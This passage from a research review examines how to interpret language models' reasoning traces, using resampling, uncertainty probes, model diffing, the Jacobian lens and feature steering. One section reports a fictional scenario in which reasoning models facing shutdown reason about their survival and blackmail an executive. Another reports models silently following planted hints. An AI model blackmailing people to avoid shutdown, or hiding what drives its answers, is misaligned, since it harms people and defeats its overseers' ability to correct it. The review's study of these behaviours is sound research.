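Bogdan and colleagues studied a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so analysing one takes about 14,400 continuations, at 100 per sentence. If the continuations average half the trace's length, that is about 30 million tokens.

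Sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those that backtracked, had the largest effects. Recalled facts and calculations mattered less. When the researchers made the model answer immediately after each sentence, calculations seemed to matter most. A calculation changes what the model would answer at that moment, but an earlier plan may have made the calculation almost certain to follow. The count of decorative steps also relied on immediate answers, so it probably has the same bias toward calculations.

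One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five base-16 digits, at four binary digits each, make 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. The expected accuracy falls from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rises sharply at sentence 13, where the model decides to convert the number to decimal. Forcing the model to answer immediately misses this turning point, because it hasn't yet done the conversion.

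Bogdan and colleagues also intervened inside the network, hiding one sentence at a time from all later tokens and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. In the binary problem, this linked the decision to recheck the 20 to the point where its conflict with 19 comes up, and to the later explanation about leading zeros. Across the 20 traces, however, the results of hiding sentences and of resampling had an average rank correlation of only 0.20. Some disagreement makes sense, because hiding a sentence measures only its direct effects. It also puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal use.

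The importance of plans and backtracking fits both the search view and the policy version of the heuristics view, because switching approaches can change the outcome whether the model compared its options or responded to a cue.

### Removing an idea that keeps coming back

A model may also return to a deleted idea ten sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore remove the idea, continue the trace, and remove it again wherever it reappears. They define the idea's resilience as the number of interventions this takes. They then calculate importance only from continuations in which the idea never returns.

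They applied this to a fictional scenario in which a company's AI system learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" were the easiest to remove, usually after one to four interventions, and removing them hardly changed the outcome (an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail mattered more. The simpler measure from *Thought Anchors* had shown little difference between the two kinds of sentence.

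The experiment suggests that the sentences in which the model states a fear for its life do little to cause the blackmail, though a reader could easily take these traces for the thoughts of a frightened character. It doesn't rule out such a character, because the prompt describes the shutdown and could influence every sentence even if the model never mentions survival. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and do not consider it definitive.

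They also tested whether it matters that the model could have written an inserted sentence itself. The inserted sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Whether they were handwritten, taken from other models or taken from the same model in a different context, they had little effect on the final decision. Sentences that the model produced at that exact point had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail entirely.

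In the blackmail scenario, the handwritten sentences shifted the local plan in 65% of cases, almost as often as the model's own sentences (67%), but the model apparently tends to return to its earlier course afterwards. Experiments that plant an error or insert "wait" may therefore underestimate how much such text matters when the model writes it itself. But the model's own sentences may also have contained more information, such as a specific alternative to blackmail. Comparing natural and handwritten sentences with the same content would separate the two explanations.

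In another experiment, Macar and colleagues studied hints that a model follows without mentioning them. They took traces in which a hint had led the model to a wrong answer, then moved the opening sentences into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen the hint. They conclude that an unmentioned hint nudges many small decisions, including whether to backtrack.

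The gradual rise is weaker evidence than the missing "Wait", because every trace in the experiment ended in the hinted answer. Any trace that ends in answer B will make B more likely as the model reads more of it. Traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would be the right comparison.

### What each view asks researchers to look for

The three views predict different things inside a model, so testing them requires different methods. Describing the reasoning trace as state also raises the question of what information later forward passes take from its tokens.

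| Account of the trace | What should be there | Methods that look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Alternatives, estimates of their promise, a choice among them | Trees extracted from traces; probes for promise; pruning of branches |
| Simulation | Representations of voices or traits that shape the text | Sparse autoencoder features; steering |
| Heuristics | Cues that trigger a type of step | Model diffing; changing one cue at a time; circuits for triggers |
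| Tokens as state | Information that later passes use | Altering or hiding tokens; decoding activations |

Researchers using these methods tend to describe their findings in the terms of the view that motivated the method. Each method therefore needs a control whose result could count against that view.

### Trees, and estimates of promise

*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) converts traces into graphs by dividing each trace into segments that contain an answer, making every distinct answer a node, and describing the transitions with a fixed set of labels. The resulting graph always looks like a walk from one answer to another, and it reduces all the exploration before the first answer to a single node.

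A judge's instructions can have the same effect. *Thought Anchors*, by Bogdan and colleagues, used GPT-4o to label each sentence and list the earlier sentences it depends on. The prompt told it to "make sure there is a path from earlier sentences to the final answer." A judge that follows this instruction will report a connected argument even if the trace contains none. The paper's main results come from resampling and attention, so they don't depend on these links.

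Researchers can test for this problem by giving the judge traces with shuffled paragraphs or traces spliced together from unrelated problems. If the trees are equally tidy, their structure comes from the judge. Researchers should also test whether the tree predicts the model's choices and whether pruning the tree changes those choices, as Chen and colleagues did for four-in-a-row.

A search also needs to estimate how promising each state is. *ThoughtProbe* (2025) trains a classifier on a model's activations and uses it to decide which branches of reasoning to explore. This can show that the activations contain information about how promising a state is. But an outside program does the branching, so the model may not use that information when it writes a trace by itself.

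Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, predict correctness from the model's uncertainty along the trace. One of their measures is entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

which is zero if the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability p spreads over more candidates. They calculated three such measures for the next token and for the eventual answer, then summarised each curve by its early, middle and late averages, its slope and how straight it was. A simple classifier used the resulting 30 numbers to tell correct traces from incorrect ones.

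On grade-school mathematics, the classifier ranked a correct trace above an incorrect one up to 81% of the time, where chance is 50%. In the best case, it did almost as well after 300 tokens. Uncertainty fell more steeply in correct traces. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method scored 0.783, compared with 0.702 for an earlier method that examined the model's internal circuits. But on a set of small logic puzzles, the classifier performed close to chance for two of the five models.

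A steep fall in uncertainty could mean that the model has found a good line of reasoning and represents it as promising, as the search view suggests. But each model wrote only one trace per question, so the classifier may have learned to detect easy questions instead. Comparing correct and incorrect traces for the same question would remove this effect. To test whether the model uses an estimate of how promising a line is, researchers could find the direction in its activations that represents this estimate and steer against it. If the model uses the estimate, it should then abandon good lines more often.

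### Differences after training, and single cues

Model diffing compares a model before and after reasoning training, which suits the heuristics view because newly learned triggers should show up as differences. The Google DeepMind team takes the attempt to rebuild reasoning models by steering their base models as evidence that the differences are concentrated in a few reflexes, such as backtracking. Bogdan and colleagues report that certain attention operations focus on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks, and appear to do so more strongly in the reasoning model than in its base model. Switching off these operations lowered accuracy more than switching off random ones.

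Any two versions of a model differ somewhere, though, so a method that sorts the differences into a few sentence types will always find a few reflexes. A useful control is a third version given the same amount of further training, but on ordinary text or clean solutions. Differences that also appear in this version are not specific to reasoning.

Changing one cue at a time tests the triggers more directly. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job, and changed only the name on each résumé to suggest a different gender and ethnicity. They generated 500 traces for each version, grouped similar sentences, and measured how each group changed the chance of an interview. One common remark that strongly lowered the chance was that the candidate was overqualified.

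Macar and colleagues then compared the names that suggested a Black woman with those that suggested a white man. Differences in how often each kind of sentence appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions. So the name seems to affect decisions largely by changing which considerations the model writes down, as the policy version of the heuristics view would predict. However, this link was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés, and the researchers had selected those eight because the model's decisions on them varied.

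Sensitivity to a name doesn't show that a model relies on cues throughout its trace, since a careful search could also start from a biased impression. Researchers need to change details that should not matter, such as the layout, and equally prominent details that should, such as years of experience. A model that relies on surface cues should respond to the irrelevant details as readily as to the relevant ones.

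Single-pass methods work best for the trigger, because the model produces "wait" in one forward pass. Researchers can use these methods to trace which earlier tokens made the word likely. If the trace leads back to two failed attempts, researchers would still need the test proposed for the 24 game, which keeps the recent failures the same and varies the options already tried.

### What later passes take from the text

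Levy and colleagues argue that researchers should decode reasoning tokens as state instead of reading them as English. For example, the Catalan function that adds 10 to every number writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and then 52. If a researcher changes the 15 to 16, the last number becomes 54, an increase of 2. It would have increased by 22 if the function had applied its formula to the numbers as written. From changes like these, the researcher can infer that the function subtracts 10 before it calculates.

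With language models, researchers can also decode the activations. A July 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it averages over 1,000 prompts how a small change in the layer's vector h affects the final vector at the same position and all later ones:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

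The lens lists words that an activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers.

The researchers also tested whether the model uses what the lens shows. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When they replaced the spider vector with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, so the model seems to use the concept to work out the answer, although a swap could also work if the new vector carried the answer directly.

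The study compares these representations to a global workspace, a term from a theory of the human brain in which many specialised processes share information through a common store. Some of Claude's tasks don't depend on this store. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in these representations. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was equally readable in the representations during both tasks, but it influenced only the choice of author.

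Any probe can pick up information that is easy to read in the activations but doesn't affect what the model does, so a successful readout needs a swap or a deletion to back it up. The swap experiments used short prompts and usually took place within one forward pass, so they show how a model might carry out a single step of a trace, but not how it chooses between steps. The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to single tokens.

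Such tools will matter more if models stop writing out their steps. The Google DeepMind team thinks the field will probably move to latent reasoning models, and gives high priority to ways of translating these models' vectors back into language.

### Features and the pull of their labels

Two methods that suit the simulation view are finding features that represent voices or traits and steering the model with them. The interpretability company Goodfire trained the first public sparse autoencoders on the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* reports features for behaviours such as backtracking, and one labelled "Answer Quickly".

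Steering R1 failed from the first token of its trace and worked only after R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English traces begin with "Okay,", and Goodfire suspects that the model treats the opening almost as part of the prompt. The phrase seems to function more like a fixed header, even though it sounds like a person turning to a problem.

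When Goodfire made some features much too strong, R1 returned to its original behaviour before its text became incoherent. Goodfire suggests that the model may implicitly recognise its own confusion and correct course, but says it has not studied the effect systematically. A simpler explanation is that a feature far outside its normal range no longer has its usual effect on later layers. Pushing the activations equally far in random directions would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that was correcting itself should also recover from random disturbances.

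Labels like these encourage researchers to describe the model as a character, and the Jacobian lens adds to this effect because it can only return words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that after the training that turns a base model into an assistant, the lens shows reactions such as empathy while the model is still reading the user's message. It shows "fictional" when Claude plays another character, and "damn" when the model fails to suppress a thought it was told not to have. The simulation view predicts such representations, but "damn" could equally mark a detected error rather than a simulated speaker's annoyance.

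A better test removes the representation and checks whether the behaviour changes. The study trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better even without interruptions, and words such as "honest" appeared in the lens's output. Removing those representations largely undid the improvement, so they influenced the model's behaviour.

That still doesn't show that the model simulates a person, because a representation of honesty could work as a rule without being part of any character. Researchers could compare the feature for a supposed sceptic with equally active features that have impersonal labels, such as "mismatch with the target". Kim and colleagues made a broader comparison, testing their surprise feature against random ones. If steering with the impersonal features improves checking just as much, the sceptic is only a name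 for an error signal. If steering with the sceptic's feature also changes opinions, tone and choice of evidence as people would expect of a sceptic, the simulation view has a stronger case.
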